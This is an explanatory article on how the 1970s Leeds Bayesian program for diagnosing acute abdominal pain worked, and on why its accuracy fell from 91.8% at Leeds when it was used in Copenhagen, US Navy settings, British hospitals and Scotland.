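# Performance loss of computer diagnostic aids transferred to new hospitals

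## How did the early diagnostic programs reach a diagnosis?

By the 1970s, a number of hospitals and universities had built programs for computer-aided diagnosis. These programs took the findings a doctor had recorded about a patient (symptoms, signs noticed on examination and test results) and returned a probability for each disease on a fixed list. Many did well at their home hospital, where past patients had supplied the program's figures, but several did much worse at a new hospital. The best-known case is a program from Leeds, in the north of England, for diagnosing the cause of sudden abdominal pain. Its top-ranked disease was correct for 91.8% of patients at Leeds in 1971, but for only about 65% in Copenhagen.

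In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis* in the journal *Science*, arguing that logic and probability theory could describe how a doctor gets from symptoms to a disease. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper in describing the field's roots. Working programs followed within a few years, including one from 1961 that chose between 33 types of heart disorder. Most of them covered a narrow range of diseases and never got past the experimental stage. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979) reviewed 58 studies that had tested a program on real cases. Sixty per cent of the studies used Bayes' theorem, as did the Leeds program.

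### The Leeds program

The Leeds definition of acute abdominal pain is pain that began within the week before the patient reached hospital. The surgeon has to decide whether to operate. An inflamed appendix can burst if the surgeon waits, but many patients with similar pain get better without surgery and don't benefit from it. A team under the surgeon Tim de Dombal built a program to help with this decision, and Jane Horrocks and colleagues described it in the *British Medical Journal* in 1972. Later writers call the program AAPHelp.

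The program chose between seven diagnoses:

- appendicitis
- diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the wall of the large bowel)
- perforated peptic ulcer
- cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder)
- small-bowel obstruction
- pancreatitis
- non-specific abdominal pain, the label for acute pain for which doctors find no cause needing surgery

The last of these was by far the most common. Of the 304 patients the team followed at Leeds in 1971, 149 received that diagnosis. Only eight had a condition missing from the list, which is one reason the team chose this problem. The program could not diagnose those eight correctly, because it always divided its 100% among the seven diagnoses on the list.

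Herzig's (1976) master's thesis describes the Leeds procedure. A doctor examined the patient and filled in a printed form, in English, with a heading for each thing to ask or look for, such as where the pain started, where it was now, what made it worse, whether the patient had vomited, and whether the abdomen was tender. Someone else entered the findings into the computer as three-digit codes. The computer compared the findings with records from 600 past patients with acute abdominal pain and printed the result in nearly ordinary English. The printout repeated the findings so that the doctor could catch coding mistakes.

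One printout that Herzig reproduces concerns a woman over 70 who had had pain in the middle of her abdomen for more than 48 hours. The pain came in waves and was getting worse. She was vomiting and constipated, her abdomen was swollen, and she had a scar from earlier surgery. The program gave small-bowel obstruction 99.99% and every other disease .00. The printout also showed that the computer had diagnosed small-bowel obstruction 21 times between 1971 and 1973 and had been right 19 times.

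The doctor could ignore the program's output. The Leeds team compared the program to a stethoscope, which improves one of the doctor's abilities but leaves the decision to the doctor.

The hardware changed quickly, but the underlying calculation was still Bayes' theorem. According to Wong and colleagues, the first installation ran on a 4.7-tonne KDF-9 computer, and a diagnosis could take 20 minutes. *A Computer-Aided Diagnostic System Using a Small Desk-Top Computer-Calculator* (Horrocks, 1974) described a version for a Wang desktop machine that took three to five minutes, cost less than £1,000 a year and could be learnt in half an hour. By the time *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) was published, hospitals were running the program on Apple and Commodore microcomputers, with a new database of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

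### Bayes' rule and the independence assumption

The program needs two sorts of number, and both come from counting patients in the database.

The prior probability of a disease is how common it is among the patients seen, before anyone considers their findings. If 30 of every 100 patients in the database had appendicitis, its prior probability is 0.3. The conditional probability of a finding is how often doctors recorded it in patients who had a given disease. If they recorded a certain kind of tenderness in 60 of every 100 appendicitis patients, the conditional probability of that tenderness in appendicitis is 0.6. The same tenderness has a separate conditional probability for each of the other diseases, such as pancreatitis and cholecystitis.

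Bayes' rule combines the two. Write D₁ to Dₘ for the diseases on the list and F for everything recorded about the patient. The probability of disease Dⱼ, given those findings, is

P(Dⱼ | F) = P(Dⱼ) × P(F | Dⱼ) ÷ [P(D₁) × P(F | D₁) + … + P(Dₘ) × P(F | Dₘ)]

The top of the fraction is the prior probability of the disease multiplied by the chance that a patient with that disease would have these findings. The bottom is the sum of these products for all the diseases on the list, so that the calculated probabilities total 100%.

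P(F | Dⱼ) is hard to estimate because F is a whole combination of findings. Twenty findings, each either present or absent, can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways. Herzig calculates that counting combinations directly would require several million patients with each disease to give reasonable estimates, whereas Leeds had 600 patients in all.

So the builders assumed that findings are unrelated to one another within each disease. Under this independence assumption the probability of the combination is just the product of the separate probabilities:

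P(F | Dⱼ) = P(f₁ | Dⱼ) × P(f₂ | Dⱼ) × … × P(fₙ | Dⱼ)

If findings are assumed to be independent within each disease, a program with twenty yes-or-no findings needs only twenty numbers per disease, and data from a few hundred patients are enough to estimate most of them roughly. Gammerman and Thatcher call this version of Bayes' theorem "Simple Bayes" in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms* and note that most computer diagnosis relied on it.

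The assumption applies only within each disease. Tenderness and loss of appetite may well still occur together across a whole ward, because appendicitis causes both. But the assumption requires that, among patients who all have appendicitis, those with tenderness are no more likely than the rest to have lost their appetite.

### A worked example

Suppose the only possible diagnoses are appendicitis and non-specific abdominal pain. In the 1971 Leeds series, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain, so the prior odds of appendicitis are 85 to 149. The two findings used below were on the Leeds form, but their conditional probabilities are invented for illustration.

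The patient has rebound tenderness, which is pain when the doctor stops pressing on the abdomen. Suppose doctors record this in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of those with non-specific pain. The finding is then six times as common in appendicitis, so its likelihood ratio is 6. The patient has also lost their appetite, which doctors record in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others, giving a likelihood ratio of 3.5.

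| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Odds of appendicitis | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 85 | 149 | 0.57 to 1 | 36% |
| With rebound tenderness | 85 × 0.6 = 51 | 149 × 0.1 = 14.9 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| With lost appetite as well | 51 × 0.7 = 35.7 | 14.9 × 0.2 = 2.98 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The program prints 92% for appendicitis and 8% for non-specific pain. Read as a head count, the bottom row means that among 234 patients like those at Leeds, about 39 would have both findings, and about 36 of those 39 would have appendicitis. The shortcut with odds gives the same answer, since 85/149 × 6 × 3.5 is about 12, or odds of about 12 to 1 in favor of appendicitis.

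The program also counts findings that the doctor checked for and found absent. If this patient had lost appetite but had no rebound tenderness, the program would use 0.4 and 0.9 (the shares of patients without rebound tenderness) in place of 0.6 and 0.1. The probability of appendicitis would drop to 47%, and non-specific pain would become the most likely diagnosis.

The program can also count the same evidence twice when findings are related. Suppose the form in the example had a second entry for rebound tenderness under another name, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. A patient with rebound tenderness would have both entries marked, so the program would multiply by 6 twice and print 95%, although the single finding supports only 77%. Real findings seldom overlap completely, but many overlap partly, such as nausea and vomiting, which had separate entries on the Leeds form.

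Researchers at the time disagreed about how much this mattered. Norusis and Jacquez argued in 1975 that even slight links between findings push a program's error rate well above the lowest achievable. Herzig ran computer simulations with six diseases and six findings and saw the same tendency, with accuracy falling as the findings departed further from independence. Yet programs that assumed independence were often right anyway, and Herzig remarks that the literature had done little to explain why. Counting evidence twice distorts the size of the probability more readily than it changes which disease ranks first, which is probably part of the explanation. In the double-counted example, appendicitis ranks first whether its probability is 77% or 95%.

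More sophisticated formulas also seem to have added little accuracy. Rogers and colleagues cite Croft's comparison of ten statistical methods on one set of data, in which accuracy differed by 13%. Croft thought this difference small compared with the effect of other factors. Programs using Bayes' theorem on different sets of data ranged from 57% to 100% accuracy, and the reviewers attributed most of that spread to the number and type of diseases involved. This suggests that the results of a program moved to a new hospital depend heavily on the patients there and less on the formula.

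### Programs built on experts' rules

Some builders did not use probabilities. Rogers and colleagues call their programs "logical", as against "statistical" ones like the Leeds program. A logical, or rule-based, program works through a sequence of "if A, then B" steps, and the answer at each step determines the next question. One branch might be "if the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, check for tenderness there; if it is tender, consider appendicitis". The designers write these rules from what they know or what experts tell them, so they need far fewer patient records. This approach resembles a doctor's reasoning more closely than that of a statistical program, which uses all the findings at once and whose probabilities change whenever someone recounts the patients.

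The distinction between statistical and rule-based programs is not sharp. Some researchers objected to it because experts' rules summarize their experience with the patients they have treated, which makes the rules indirectly statistical. Rogers and colleagues kept the distinction because a rule-based program does no explicit statistical calculation. That is a fair way to classify the programs, but the objection still has some force when a program moves to a new hospital, since an expert's experience also comes from particular hospitals.

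Some programs were hybrids that used Bayes' rule with probabilities estimated by doctors. Leaper and colleagues, of the Leeds team, tried both sources in 1972 and got 91.1% accuracy with figures from medical records and 82.2% with doctors' estimates. A 1974 comparison by Birk and colleagues also favored records, 84% to less than 70%. However, Gustafson and colleagues had found in 1971 that estimates did just as well and took less time and money to collect. The Leeds comparison took place at the home hospital, where one would expect figures from records to perform at their best.

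### Accuracy, calibration and case mix

Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the program's most probable disease matches the final diagnosis, which doctors accept as true after an operation, at discharge or at follow-up. This measure is crude because it ignores how high a probability the program gave that disease. In the worked example, if the patient did have appendicitis, a program that printed 51% for appendicitis would score the same as one that printed 92%. Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, so missing a burst ulcer counts no more than operating on a healthy appendix.

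A program is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the diagnoses it gives 90% prove correct. A program can rank diseases well and still be badly calibrated, as the double-counted tenderness suggests. In the 1960s Templeton and colleagues, who were diagnosing congenital heart disease from X-rays, used calibration to test the independence assumption. According to Herzig, they averaged the probabilities the program gave its first choices and compared the average with the share of first choices that were right. If the findings were independent, the two should roughly agree. The Leeds printout for the woman with the obstructed bowel gave her doctor two different grounds for confidence in the diagnosis, a probability of 99.99% and, below it, a track record of 19 right out of 21, or about 90%. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the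 program was badly calibrated, because the other 20 cases may have had lower probabilities than hers.

Case mix means which diseases a hospital's patients have, how severe those diseases are, and how the patients came to be there. Every number in a statistical program reflects the case mix in its database. Herzig points out that builders had usually drawn on people referred to a specialised department, and warns that figures valid for one population may be invalid for another. The 1971 Leeds patients, for example, were emergencies who had come through the hospital's receiving room to a single surgical unit, after the receiving-room staff had sent many others home. The counts of 85 and 149 in the worked example therefore describe only the patients who were sent on to that unit. A program using those counts would start from the same odds in any other hospital, whatever its case mix, until somebody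 there replaced them.

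## How accurate was the Leeds program at home, and what did that figure depend on?

The 91.8% figure comes from a trial that ran from 1 January to 1 December 1971 on one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. De Dombal's team tried to include every emergency patient who came into the unit with acute abdominal pain, and included 304. They left out a two-week-old baby and an unconscious patient, neither of whom could give a history, and one patient whose diagnosis was still in doubt after an operation.

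The team gave the program the findings the registrar recorded on first seeing each patient. (A registrar is a surgeon in training, senior to the newly qualified house surgeon.) They kept the program's answer from the doctors in charge so that it could not affect treatment. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation, though many patients with non-specific pain got better without one.

*Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) classes the Leeds trial as a test on new patients at the program's home hospital. Builders sometimes score a program on the same patients who supplied its probabilities, which makes it look better than it is, but the Leeds team did not.

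| Final diagnosis | Patients | Program right | Most senior clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific abdominal pain | 149 | 136 | 117 |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| Cholecystitis | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Perforated peptic ulcer | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Diseases not on the list | 8 | 0 | 1 |
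| All patients | 304 | 279 (91.8%) | 242 (79.6%) |

Registrars, whose findings went into the program, were right 77.0% of the time. House surgeons were right for 72.2% of the 266 patients they diagnosed. The program missed only one case of appendicitis, and it wrongly put appendicitis first for only six patients with non-specific pain, compared with 27 for the senior clinicians.

The gap in accuracy between the program and the senior clinicians is too wide to be chance. With 304 patients, the 91.8% figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so sampling error can't explain a later fall to 65%.

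Of the program's 25 failures, eight were the patients with unlisted diseases, and two were patients who got no diagnosis because the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter. The other 15 had usable findings and a listed disease, but the program's diagnosis was wrong. The team also gave a second accuracy figure, 94.9% (279 of 294), which excludes the first ten patients. They thought 91.8% was more realistic, because a working hospital can't know in advance that all its patients will have one of the seven listed diseases.

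Both figures mostly measure how well the program told appendicitis from non-specific abdominal pain. Those two diagnoses account for 220 of its 279 correct answers. The other five diseases had only 62 patients in total, and the perfect score on perforated ulcers, for example, is based on seven patients. A program that diagnosed everyone with non-specific abdominal pain would have scored 49%.

The result held up when the trial continued. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the program was right for 91.5% of 552 patients and the senior clinicians for 81.2%. Subtracting the first 304 patients leaves 248, for whom the program was right about 91% of the time and the clinicians about 83%. The clinicians had improved during the trial.

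### Conditions that favored the home figure

The findings came from registrars. When a trial in eight British hospitals later produced lower results than the original studies, Adams and colleagues called the difference understandable, because the original work had dealt with registrars and theirs with more junior doctors. The doctors' seniority plausibly explains part of the difference, but the 1971 figures suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. House surgeons' own diagnoses were about five points less accurate than registrars'. If their findings were worse to a similar degree, a program relying on them would lose some accuracy, but far less than 25 points. This is a rough guide at best, because taking a history and reaching a diagnosis are different skills.

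The findings were also unusually clean. Hasman's 1999 commentary on the trial, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, notes that the team dropped items that doctors interpreted very differently and carefully defined the rest. *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that agreed definitions of this kind quickly reduced disagreement between doctors. A research assistant entered the data, rather than a busy clinician. Counting the two patients without agreed findings as failures lowered the program's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But this rule implies that doctors settled on one version of the findings for the other 302 patients, and few hospitals would go to that trouble in ordinary use.

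Receiving-room staff had already screened the patients, and those they admitted reached the registrar later in the illness. Abdominal signs change over hours, and the Leeds team remarked that a case that is very puzzling at first may be obvious by the next morning. The receiving-room doctors, who saw these patients earliest, had matched the final diagnosis in only 44.8% of them. Timing also put the program at a disadvantage to the senior clinician, who often examined the patient some hours after the registrar, when the signs were clearer still.

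This filter changes the case mix more at some hospitals than at others. Adams and colleagues give counts from the early 1980s, before their hospitals had the program. At Whipps Cross in London, 67% of the patients who arrived with acute abdominal pain had non-specific pain, but only 45% of those admitted did. At the Leeds General Infirmary, the shares were 51% and 48%. So at Leeds the filter may have mattered less by changing the proportion of non-specific pain than by changing the stage of illness at which the program's findings were taken and by keeping rarer diseases off the ward.

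Those rarer diseases limited how accurate the program could be. On the Leeds unit in 1971, more than 97% of patients fell under the seven headings, partly because the team used "non-specific abdominal pain" broadly enough to cover urinary infections and other conditions that needed no surgery. Liu and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 552 patients on a British surgical ward (probably the extended Leeds series, given the number) and 991 who came in through an accident and emergency department. Diseases outside the seven headings accounted for 4% of cases on the ward and nearly 12% in the emergency department, where most were urinary or gynecological.

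If the program were used in that emergency department and kept its 94.9% accuracy on listed diseases, its overall accuracy would drop to about 84%, even though it would still tell the seven diagnoses apart as well as before. If urinary problems counted as non-specific pain, as urinary infections did at Leeds, overall accuracy would be about 89%.

Finally, the developers were present throughout, following the patients alongside the clinical team, running the program and counting the results. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of this line of research, Sutton (1989) complained of poor trial design, bias and selective reporting. The 1971 trial is less open to these criticisms than most, since the team took nearly every eligible patient, hid the program's answers and counted the awkward cases as failures. Even so, developers at their own hospital can correct a misread form or a misunderstood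 question before it affects the result, without meaning to make the program look better.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure this advantage across 30 tests of diagnostic aids for abdominal pain. They scored each test by its diagnostic odds ratio for appendicitis, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with appendicitis divided by the odds in patients without it. Among tests on new patients, the odds ratio was about eight times as high at the hospital where the aid originated as it was elsewhere (95% confidence interval 3 to 22). When developers tested their own aid, the odds ratio was about three times as high as when outsiders tested it (1.3 to 6.8).

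These two effects overlap and shouldn't be multiplied together, because developers ran all eight tests that used new patients at a home hospital. The comparison also isn't independent evidence about Leeds, because three of those eight tests were of the Leeds program, including the two with the highest odds ratios in the review.

### The emergency department of the same hospital

A study a few years later tested the program in the same building without several of these conditions. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) followed 1,537 patients who came to that department of the Leeds General Infirmary over 13 months. The study excluded 341 whose pain had lasted more than a week, was incidental to another condition or had gone by the time they arrived. Doctors in the department diagnosed the remaining 1,196 using a structured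 case sheet, and the program then diagnosed the same patients.

The program correctly diagnosed 69.9% of patients with surgical disorders. The department's doctors correctly diagnosed 61% in the same group, up from 40% before the study.

The 69.9% and 91.8% figures are not directly comparable, because the first excludes patients with non-specific pain and the second includes them. These patients were the largest group on the ward, and the program diagnosed them well there. If half the emergency patients had surgical disorders and half had non-specific pain, and the program recognized non-specific pain as well as it did in 1971, its overall accuracy would have been about 80%.

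The 1971 table allows a fairer comparison. It includes 155 patients with surgical disorders, excluding those with non-specific pain but counting the eight with unlisted diseases, all of whom needed urgent surgery. The program was right in 143 of the 155, or 92%. Accuracy in this group was therefore about 22 points lower in the emergency department than on the ward, provided the two studies used roughly the same definition of a surgical disorder.

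The hospital and the city were the same, and two of the original team, Horrocks and de Dombal, co-wrote the study. But the program was now used in the emergency department, on patients whom no other hospital doctor had yet sorted and with findings from the department's own staff. Senior clinicians on the ward had been right in 81% of the 1971 patients with surgical disorders, against 61% for the emergency doctors. Some of that gap reflects the emergency doctors' lesser experience, but it also suggests that patients were harder to diagnose at that stage, for doctors as well as for the program.

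The study can't separate these influences because the patients, the timing and the doctors all changed together. Measuring the doctors' effect would have required having registrars examine the same patients and running both sets of findings through the program.

### Leaving the ward and leaving the city

The program lost 22 points of accuracy among surgical patients within the Infirmary, nearly as much as the overall loss of about 27 points between Leeds and Copenhagen. The causes of the first loss don't necessarily explain four-fifths of the second. A hospital that runs the program on admitted patients, with experienced surgeons taking the findings, keeps most of the Leeds conditions. If accuracy also falls sharply there, the loss must have other causes.

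An ideal test would change only the hospital and keep the other conditions the same. Liu and colleagues list two studies that partly do this, because members of the Leeds team tested their own program at a different center. In the first, which Horrocks published in 1976, the program recognized 31 of 34 cases of appendicitis and wrongly suspected it in only one of 70 other patients, which is close to its performance at home. In the second, which Staniland published in 1980, it recognized 83 of 102 cases and wrongly suspected appendicitis in 47 of 211 other patients, which is far worse. The program could therefore work well at a new site, but having its developers in charge did not guarantee that it would.

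Hasman reports that doctors in different places interpreted the program's terms differently, and that different referral policies could change the prior probabilities. Such differences are less likely between two departments of one hospital than between hospitals in different cities or countries.

On this evidence, a hospital that used the program in its emergency department, with junior doctors recording the findings, could expect accuracy of perhaps 70 to 80% even if its patients and medical vocabulary were the same as those in Leeds. A fall to that range is therefore weak evidence that they differed. The evidence is much stronger where accuracy fell further, or where it fell on a surgical ward with experienced doctors recording the findings.

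## How far did accuracy fall when the Leeds program moved?

In 1976 de Dombal's group and researchers at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen tried the program on Danish patients. It diagnosed about 65% of them correctly, below the 70 to 80% one might expect from putting the program in an emergency department with junior doctors, so problems specific to Copenhagen probably lowered accuracy further. Over the next 15 years or so, other teams tested versions of the program in San Diego, on American submarines, in eight British hospitals and in Scotland. None of these tests came close to the 91.8% accuracy of 1971.

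### Copenhagen

The Copenhagen group published its result in a book that de Dombal co-edited. Bjerregaard, Brynitz and colleagues returned to the subject in *Evaluation of use of the computer in the differential diagnosis* (1978), published in a Danish medical journal. Recent writers mostly take the 65% figure from Lea and Jones, who cited it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. The newsletter article *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures* reprints the passage.

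Lea and Jones attribute the fall partly to differences in how diseases presented and how people described their pain. Pancreatitis, for example, presented differently, possibly because drinking habits differed. They also cite Copenhagen's inclusion of patients with urinary stones or infected fallopian tubes, whom the Leeds database left out. In *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, Lilford, who later worked with de Dombal in Leeds, points to age, sex and referral patterns. Neither account quantifies any of these causes.

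Unlisted diseases can't fully explain the drop. If the program had kept its 94.9% accuracy on the seven listed diagnoses, overall accuracy would have fallen to 65% only if nearly a third of the Copenhagen patients had an unlisted disease. Even in the emergency department series that Liu and colleagues reproduce, under 12% of patients had one.

The Copenhagen transfer comes closest to changing only the hospital. The formula and the Leeds figures stayed the same, and the program's developers took part. But the language and the staff who examined the patients also changed.

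*Presentation and diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in Finland* (Ikonen, Rokkanen and colleagues, 1983) compared 326 patients at a hospital in Tampere with patients in England and Norway and with 6,097 cases from around the world. The diseases occurred in very similar proportions. If the same was true of Copenhagen, the prior probabilities from Leeds would have needed little correction there, and most of the loss of accuracy would have come from the conditional probabilities or from the way staff recorded the findings.

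### San Diego and the submarines

A US nuclear submarine carried a hospital corpsman, an enlisted medic with little clinical experience, instead of a doctor. If a crew member developed severe abdominal pain, the corpsman had to decide whether to request a helicopter evacuation, which was dangerous for the patient and could end the mission. With de Dombal's cooperation, the Navy adapted the Leeds program to help corpsmen make this decision.

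*An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines* (Ryack, Henderson and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of the adapted program in the emergency room of a naval hospital in San Diego. Corpsmen near the end of their training received about eight hours of instruction in using the program. They examined patients, before a physician did where possible, and filled in the program's form. The program diagnosed 61.7% of 133 patients correctly, and the emergency room physicians 73.7%. The head counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for each disease.

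| Final diagnosis | Patients | Program right | Physicians right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific abdominal pain | 71 | 44 | 53 |
| Appendicitis | 27 | 21 | 27 |
| Dyspepsia (indigestion) | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| Cholecystitis | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Renal colic (pain from a kidney stone) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All patients | 133 | 82 | 98 |

Almost everything differed from the Leeds ward, including the disease list and the scoring. The Navy version dropped pancreatitis and added dyspepsia and renal colic. The program did poorly on the two new diagnoses, but leaving out the 24 patients who had them raises its accuracy only to 64%.

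The scoring rule doesn't explain the low figure either. Ryack and colleagues accepted a diagnosis only if the program gave it a probability above 50%, and otherwise counted the answer as non-specific pain. A correct diagnosis of appendicitis at 45%, for example, would be counted as wrong. But the rule favored the program when patients really had non-specific pain, and the program still misdiagnosed 27 of those 71 patients. It must have given some other disease a probability above 50% in each of the 27 cases, which made up more than half of its 51 errors. On the Leeds ward, it had misdiagnosed only 13 of 149 patients with non-specific pain.

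The exclusions probably raised the program's measured accuracy too. The team excluded 53 of the 186 cases it had collected because the diagnosis was unconfirmed, data were missing or the final diagnosis was "inappropriate for the evaluation". If that last phrase covers diseases missing from the list, the Leeds figure to compare with is 94.9%, which makes the fall larger.

Ryack and colleagues suspected that both the database and the corpsmen had lowered accuracy. The Leeds patients were of all ages and most had seen a doctor before they reached the hospital, whereas the Navy's patients were between 14 and 60 and had not. The corpsmen probably lacked the experience to draw out and record the findings properly. The San Diego test can't separate the two explanations, because no experienced doctor filled in the form for the same patients.

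Ryack and colleagues also pointed out that hospitals could expect to misjudge 30 to 40% of such patients at first presentation, so a score of about 62% was within the normal range. That is a reasonable objection to using the ward figure as the standard, but the physicians in the same emergency room scored 12 points higher.

On a submarine, the exact diagnosis matters less than the decision to evacuate. The program's answers would have led to the right decision for 102 of the 133 patients. Of the others, 24 would have left the ship unnecessarily and seven would have stayed aboard when they needed evacuation.

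By 1982 the Navy had a version with six possible diagnoses, which de Dombal had helped to revise for submarine crews. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Osborne, 1983) reported its first 15 months at sea. Fifty-one submarines carried the program, and another 52 carried only the form. The Navy's laboratory later ran the completed forms from the second group through the program. The report's summary gives the program 13 correct diagnoses out of 18 on the first group and eight out of eight on the second, but its case-by-case list supports only 12 and seven, or 19 of 26 (73%). By the same list, the corpsmen's own first diagnoses were also right in 19 cases.

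Four of the program's seven errors involved diseases that were not on its list. In one, the patient had a bleeding ulcer and the program diagnosed non-specific pain. The corpsman recommended evacuation anyway because the patient was vomiting blood, and the patient recovered ashore after transfusions.

With only 26 patients, true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 52 to 88%. Corpsmen also reported only 10 to 20% of their cases, partly because of the paperwork. Osborne called any conclusion from these numbers quite speculative. The sea trial therefore doesn't show whether the program was more accurate at sea than in San Diego.

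### Eight British hospitals

The largest British test was the eight-hospital study that Adams and colleagues published in 1986. For 5,739 patients, they could compare the disease the program rated most probable with the final diagnosis. The two matched in 3,911 cases, or 68.2%.

That figure excludes patients whom doctors did not run through the program because they thought the diagnosis obvious. Including them raised accuracy to over 70%. If the program was right about nearly all of them, about 350 to 425 such patients would be enough to raise it to 70%, so the omission probably made little difference.

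Adams and colleagues attributed the lower score to junior doctors having replaced registrars. They noted that their results were closer to those from two district hospitals, Airedale in Yorkshire and Bangour in Scotland, where junior doctors had also used the program. They considered the new figures a much more realistic guide to what the program could do in routine use.

Other things changed besides the users. The program now drew on the pooled international database, so the 68.2% does not measure how well the Leeds figures worked elsewhere. Research assistants, rather than doctors, operated the computer in about 40% of cases. Several hospitals used the program in the emergency department.

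The study was also only partly a transfer, because two of the eight hospitals were in Leeds, one of them the General Infirmary. Together they supplied 44% of the patients seen while the program was in use. Adams and colleagues give only a combined score for the program. If it had kept its 1971 accuracy of 91.8% at the two Leeds hospitals, and they had supplied the same share of the 5,739 patients, its accuracy at the other six would have been only about 50%. It is more likely that accuracy was well below 91.8% in Leeds too.

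### Scotland

The lowest scores came from Scotland. In *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton tested a Leeds-type program on 6,962 cases at three hospitals that represented a range of practice. The program was 48 to 59% accurate, and an amended version was 56 to 62% accurate. Clinicians were right 65% of the time throughout.

The range seems to reflect differences between the three hospitals. If it does, it is too wide to be chance in a series of this size, and the program's accuracy varied by as much as 11 points between hospitals, while the clinicians' accuracy hardly varied. The amendments narrowed the gap between the best and worst results, but the program was still less accurate than the clinicians.

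Accuracy could also change at a hospital that already had the program. Wong and colleagues describe a 1992 audit by Stonebridge and colleagues, which followed the Leeds program at a Scottish center over 15 years. At first the program correctly diagnosed 78% of patients and outperformed all the clinicians. By the end it correctly diagnosed 55%, below the average for resident doctors, whose accuracy had stayed about the same. The transfer would therefore have seemed fairly successful if tested in the early years, but the accuracy at the end was within Sutton's range.

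Susan Clamp, who worked on the original program and co-wrote the paper by Wong and colleagues, recalls that doctors tended to stop entering the more obvious cases over time. This would lower the program's accuracy even if its answers for each patient stayed the same, but it could explain the whole decline only if doctors left out a large share of patients. Suppose the program was right for 95% of obvious cases and 55% of the rest. For overall accuracy to start at 78%, more than half the patients would have to be obvious cases, and doctors would later have to stop entering all of them. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients left out was probably nearer 7%.

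### Which comparisons are fair?

A hospital's accuracy figure depends heavily on how many of its patients have the most common diagnosis. At a second Navy emergency room, in Little Creek, Virginia, 35 of 42 patients had non-specific pain, so giving everyone that diagnosis would have been right for 83% of them. Corpsmen diagnosing these patients without the program were also right for 83%, but they recognized only two of the seven who had anything else. Their higher score than the program's 61.7% in San Diego therefore doesn't show that they were better at diagnosis.

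The program appears to have done worse on the same check in the eight-hospital study. At the three hospitals where patients normally came in through the emergency department and the computer was kept there, 64% of patients had non-specific pain during the trial. Giving everyone that diagnosis would have scored within about five points of the program's 68.2%, provided the patients entered into the computer had a similar mix of diseases. On the Leeds ward in 1971, the program had beaten that rule by 43 points. An accuracy of 68% may therefore mean little where most patients have the same diagnosis, although no hospital would adopt a rule that misses every case of appendicitis.

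Comparing the program with doctors who saw the same patients is fairer, because hard-to-diagnose patients should lower both scores. When Wilson and colleagues tested the program in the Leeds emergency department, it and the doctors were both about 20 points less accurate on surgical disorders than on the ward, and the program was still more accurate than the doctors.

Away from Leeds, the program's accuracy fell much more than the doctors' did. In San Diego, the program was 30 points less accurate than on the Leeds ward, while the physicians were only six points less accurate than the Leeds senior clinicians. In Sutton's three hospitals, the program was 33 to 44 points below its Leeds figure, and the clinicians were about 15 points below theirs. So patients who were harder to diagnose could explain much of the loss inside the Infirmary, but they don't explain why the program fell behind the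 doctors elsewhere.

This comparison has weaknesses. The doctors' seniority varied, with San Diego physicians ranging from interns to attending physicians, while the figures for the Leeds ward come from the most senior clinician on each case. Doctors can also use whatever they notice about a patient, while the program has only the form. In San Diego, the physicians examined patients themselves and the program relied on trainee corpsmen, so part of its deficit is due to the corpsmen. The eight-hospital study cannot be used for this comparison because its doctors could see the program's answers, and their 65.3% accuracy covers a larger group of patients.

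Another way to avoid the differences in disease lists is to compare results for appendicitis alone, which every version of the program included. The program had recognized nearly every case on the Leeds ward, but in San Diego, where trainee corpsmen collected the findings, it recognized only 21 of 27 (78%). The rate was only slightly higher (81%) in the weaker of the two tests that members of the Leeds team ran at other centers, so the program can miss about a fifth of appendicitis cases even when its users are not inexperienced.

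### The developers' reading and the critics' reading

The developers attributed the lower scores mainly to ordinary use, where users were more junior, busier and more selective about which patients they entered. This explanation fits the San Diego result and may explain part of the result in the eight hospitals, but it fits Sutton's results less well. If staff skill determined the program's accuracy, one would expect that accuracy to vary with the clinicians' own, which was constant. This argument isn't conclusive, because the clinicians who made the diagnoses may not have been the people who recorded the findings.

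Wong and colleagues give more weight to the database. They write that later versions dealt with the Copenhagen problem by using larger and more varied data from several countries, and that accuracy then differed much less between sites in international studies of more than 15,000 patients. Smaller differences between hospitals help anyone deciding whether to install the program, but they don't guarantee high accuracy, since the program already had a pooled database when it scored 68.2%.

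Sutton drew a much harsher conclusion from the Scottish test, that systems based on Bayes' formula have no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. In a review the same year, Sutton wrote that the computer lacked "common sense" and was less accurate than clinicians. The Scottish figures support the claim about accuracy, and they come from the largest transfer and the most direct comparison with clinicians. Even the amended program fell short at its best hospital, which weakens the possible objection that doctors in Scotland may also have held back the easy cases.

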